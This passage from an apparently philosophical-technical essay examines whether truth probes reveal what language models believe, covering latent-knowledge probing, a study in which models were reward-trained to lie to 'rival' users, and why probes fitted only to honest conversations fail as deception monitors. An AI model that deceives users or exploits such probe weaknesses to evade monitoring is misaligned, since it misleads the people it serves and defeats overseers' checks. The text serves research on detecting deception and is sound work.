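The best method recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the probes trained only on Alice's easy questions and had to classify Bob's hard ones. The best method reached an AUC of 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87.

Whether the model knows the right answer while speaking for Bob depends on the task. To give Bob's verdict on a sum, the model has to work out the true sum, so we would expect its activations to contain it. On the city questions, Bob's answer depends on longitude, so the model doesn't need latitude. The best method still recovered 92% of the gap on the hard hemisphere questions. This is a more impressive demonstration that the information persists, but it weakens the case for calling the information a belief, because nothing suggests that the model was using it.

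Some prompts also ask whether Bob thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere. The model's "yes" may then be a true report of Bob's opinion, in which case the probe and the answer don't conflict, because they concern different questions.

Mallen and colleagues noticed that a probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to track either the correct answer or the model's output, because the two are the same in those prompts. On later layers, some probes did track the model's output.

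### A probe that scores below chance

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, showed how badly this ambiguity can mislead. In a simple game, the system prompt gives the value of an "access flag", either 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. If researchers fit a truth probe only to conversations with allies, they can't tell which of two things it has learned:

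| User | Flag | Answer the model should give |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

For allies, the labels for the flag and the required answer are identical, so a probe trained on either would have the same weights. For rivals, the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUCs for the flag and the required answer always add up to 1. If its AUC is 0.9 for the flag, it must be 0.1 for the required answer. Determining which of the two a probe tracks is the same problem as telling the direct translator from the human simulator.

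Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave rivals the false answer every time. At the last layer, a probe fitted to conversations with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that training to deceive had erased the truth from the model or taught the model to hide it.

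The AUC of 0.006 alone should have raised doubts about that conclusion. If the activations contained no information about the flag, the AUC would be about 0.5. A probe that puts almost every pair in the wrong order must be detecting something closely related to the truth, in this case probably the answer the model was about to give.

The experiment shows that the flag's value was still there. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two columns, because the mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labeled conversations with rivals. Anyone monitoring a real model for deception may lack labeled examples of its lies, and would then have to rely on something like the first probe.

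Probes fitted separately to each condition can mislead in a similar way. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B several versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. For one version, a probe fitted to that version's conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.080 on its conversations with rivals, while a probe carried over from another version had an AUC of 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Both probes were perfect on allies. A researcher using only the first probe would have reported that changing the wording had flipped the model's representation of the truth.

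None of this establishes that the model believed the flag was 1 while saying 0. The prompt stated the flag's value, so the probe may have been reading a copy of that value. In another version the model had to work out the value by comparing two queues, and probes could recover it only in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model deceived rivals reliably in that version. When Jayabahu pushed the activations of the fully deceptive Gemma model along the mixed probe's direction, at most 2 in 1,000 of its answers to rivals became truthful. A stronger push made a Qwen model tell rivals the truth more often when the flag was 1, but the push might only have biased the model toward answering "1".

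### One claim, four verdicts

A single example shows how the accounts of belief divide over such evidence. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose researchers test a model on the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and that whenever it doesn't answer "Canberra", it answers "Sydney":

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Truth probe's output for the claim | 0.92 |
| Answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital | 20% of the time |
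| Answers "Canberra" after the user adds "Are you sure?" | 70% of the time |
| Bet on Canberra that wins 1 point or loses 1 (breaks even at 50%) | Accepts |
| Bet on Canberra that wins 1 point or loses 2 (breaks even at 67%) | Accepts |
| Bet on Canberra that wins 1 point or loses 4 (breaks even at 80%) | Declines |

A representationalist would probably say that the model believes the claim. The probe's output suggests that the model has a representation with the right content, and the bets suggest that it uses one. The answer "Sydney" doesn't settle the question, because a representation can guide some of a model's actions without affecting its answers. This verdict is provisional, because changing the activation might not change the bets. In that case, the probe would have found information that the model doesn't act on.

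Functionalists would want more evidence before deciding. People who believe that Canberra is the capital normally say so when asked, and this model usually doesn't. It might still have a state that does most of what the belief should do. If a user wanted to visit Australia's parliament, for instance, that state should lead the model to recommend Canberra. The table includes no test of this kind, and it doesn't show whether the same state produces both the bets and the corrected answers.

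For a dispositionalist such as Schwitzgebel, the model is in between believing and not believing that Canberra is the capital of Australia. It bets as if it believes this, but usually answers as if it believes the capital is Sydney. Before giving any weight to the corrected answers, a dispositionalist should check what the model does when its first answer is right. If "Are you sure?" also makes it abandon Paris as the capital of France 70% of the time, the question only makes it switch answers, whether or not the first one was right.

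The interpretationist gives the most definite verdict, that the model believes the claim with a credence between 0.67 and 0.80. A credence in that range explains all three bets, provided the model wants points and isn't unusually cautious. The first answers then need a separate explanation, such as a habit of naming the Australian city that appears most often in text. The interpretationist could instead say the model believes the answer is Sydney, which would predict the first answers better, but would then have to explain why the model bets against that answer.

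Even if the model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the belief is true, it may not *know* it. A reliabilist would ask whether the process behind the model's bets gets other capitals right, since a model that always bets on the second-largest city it associates with a country would be right about some capitals by luck.

### Banning the words

The four parties accept every number in the table, so they may seem to be arguing about a word. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* proposes a way to test whether they are. A dispute is verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. William James's example was an argument over whether a man walking around a tree "goes round" a squirrel that keeps to the far side of the trunk. Everyone agreed on where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, and disagreed only about what "goes round" means.

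In Chalmers's test, the parties stop using the disputed word and any agreed synonyms. They then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and whose truth would settle at least part of the original dispute. If one exists, the dispute is at least partly about the facts. If not, it is wholly verbal, except in rare cases where the language has no other words for the subject. That exception shouldn't matter here, because people can still talk about states, causes, predictions and actions without the word "belief".

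Suppose the parties arguing about Canberra can't say "believe", "know" or "think". Several of their questions survive:

- Will the probe's output for other capitals, and in other kinds of conversation, still match the facts or the model's bets?
- If researchers change the activation, will the bets change, or the first answers, or both?
- Does one internal state produce the bets and the corrected answers, or does the model work out each separately?
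- Would the model answer "Canberra" if it reasoned first or if its reply started with "Can"?

These are factual questions, and researchers already have methods for most of them. But they can't yet test whether the model has any conscious experience, such as surprise on reading that Sydney is the capital. That question matters to Schwitzgebel's account, and it would remain open even if researchers stopped using the word "belief".

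Agreeing on the facts may settle the dispute between some of these views but not others. Suppose everyone agrees that one state produces the model's bets and corrected answers and also leads it to recommend Canberra to visitors. The representationalist and the functionalist will probably both say that the model has the belief, so their disagreement was mostly about the facts. A dispositionalist can accept the same findings and still call this a case of in-between belief, because the model keeps answering "Sydney". That disagreement is verbal if both sides expect the same from the model in every situation.

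Chalmers recommends replacing a disputed word with several new ones. Belief₁ could be a representation that the model uses, and belief₂ a general pattern of acting and speaking as if a claim were true. The Canberra model would then have belief₁, if the intervention worked, and only part of belief₂. Chalmers mentions belief as one of the concepts that suit his method, and thinks it matters little which new term gets the old name. Someone who insists that belief₁ is *real* belief can make a more useful claim that researchers can test, such as that belief₁ explains more of what the model does.

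The test also clarifies the disagreement over hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues call an answer known if a probe ranks it first, while Calderon and colleagues call a fact known only if the model can answer questions about it in every form. Without the word "known", both can agree that a model may contain a right answer it doesn't give to a particular question, but still disagree about whether some prompt would bring it out. Researchers could take the questions that Gekhman and colleagues' models failed to answer in 1,000 attempts and try the original Wikipedia passages, longer reasoning and first-token cues. If some prompt consistently led the model to the right answers, those answers would be hard to recall, and fewer of them would count as hidden even by Gekhman and colleagues' definition, because it compares the probe with every external method.

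Other disagreements that remain under the ban are about purposes. Someone who wants correct answers should care about whatever produces them, whether that is a probe, a second question or more time to reason. On Gekhman and colleagues' questions, using the probe to choose among 1,000 answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, which is useful even if a probe's output isn't a belief. Someone who wants to catch deception doesn't have to settle what belief is either, but does have to decide how many false alarms to tolerate, and needs a probe that works in conversations where the model is lying.

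Choosing between the probe and the answer is harder when judging whether a model lied. Chalmers points out that the meaning of a word matters when laws, contracts or promises depend on it. Suppose a company promises that its model will never state what it believes to be false. If "believes" refers to whatever a probe detects, the Canberra model breaks the promise in most conversations. If it refers to what the model consistently says under questioning, the answer "Sydney" may only be a mistake. Further experiments could show whether the activation affects the model's answers, but the company would still have to say which meaning of "believes" its promise used.
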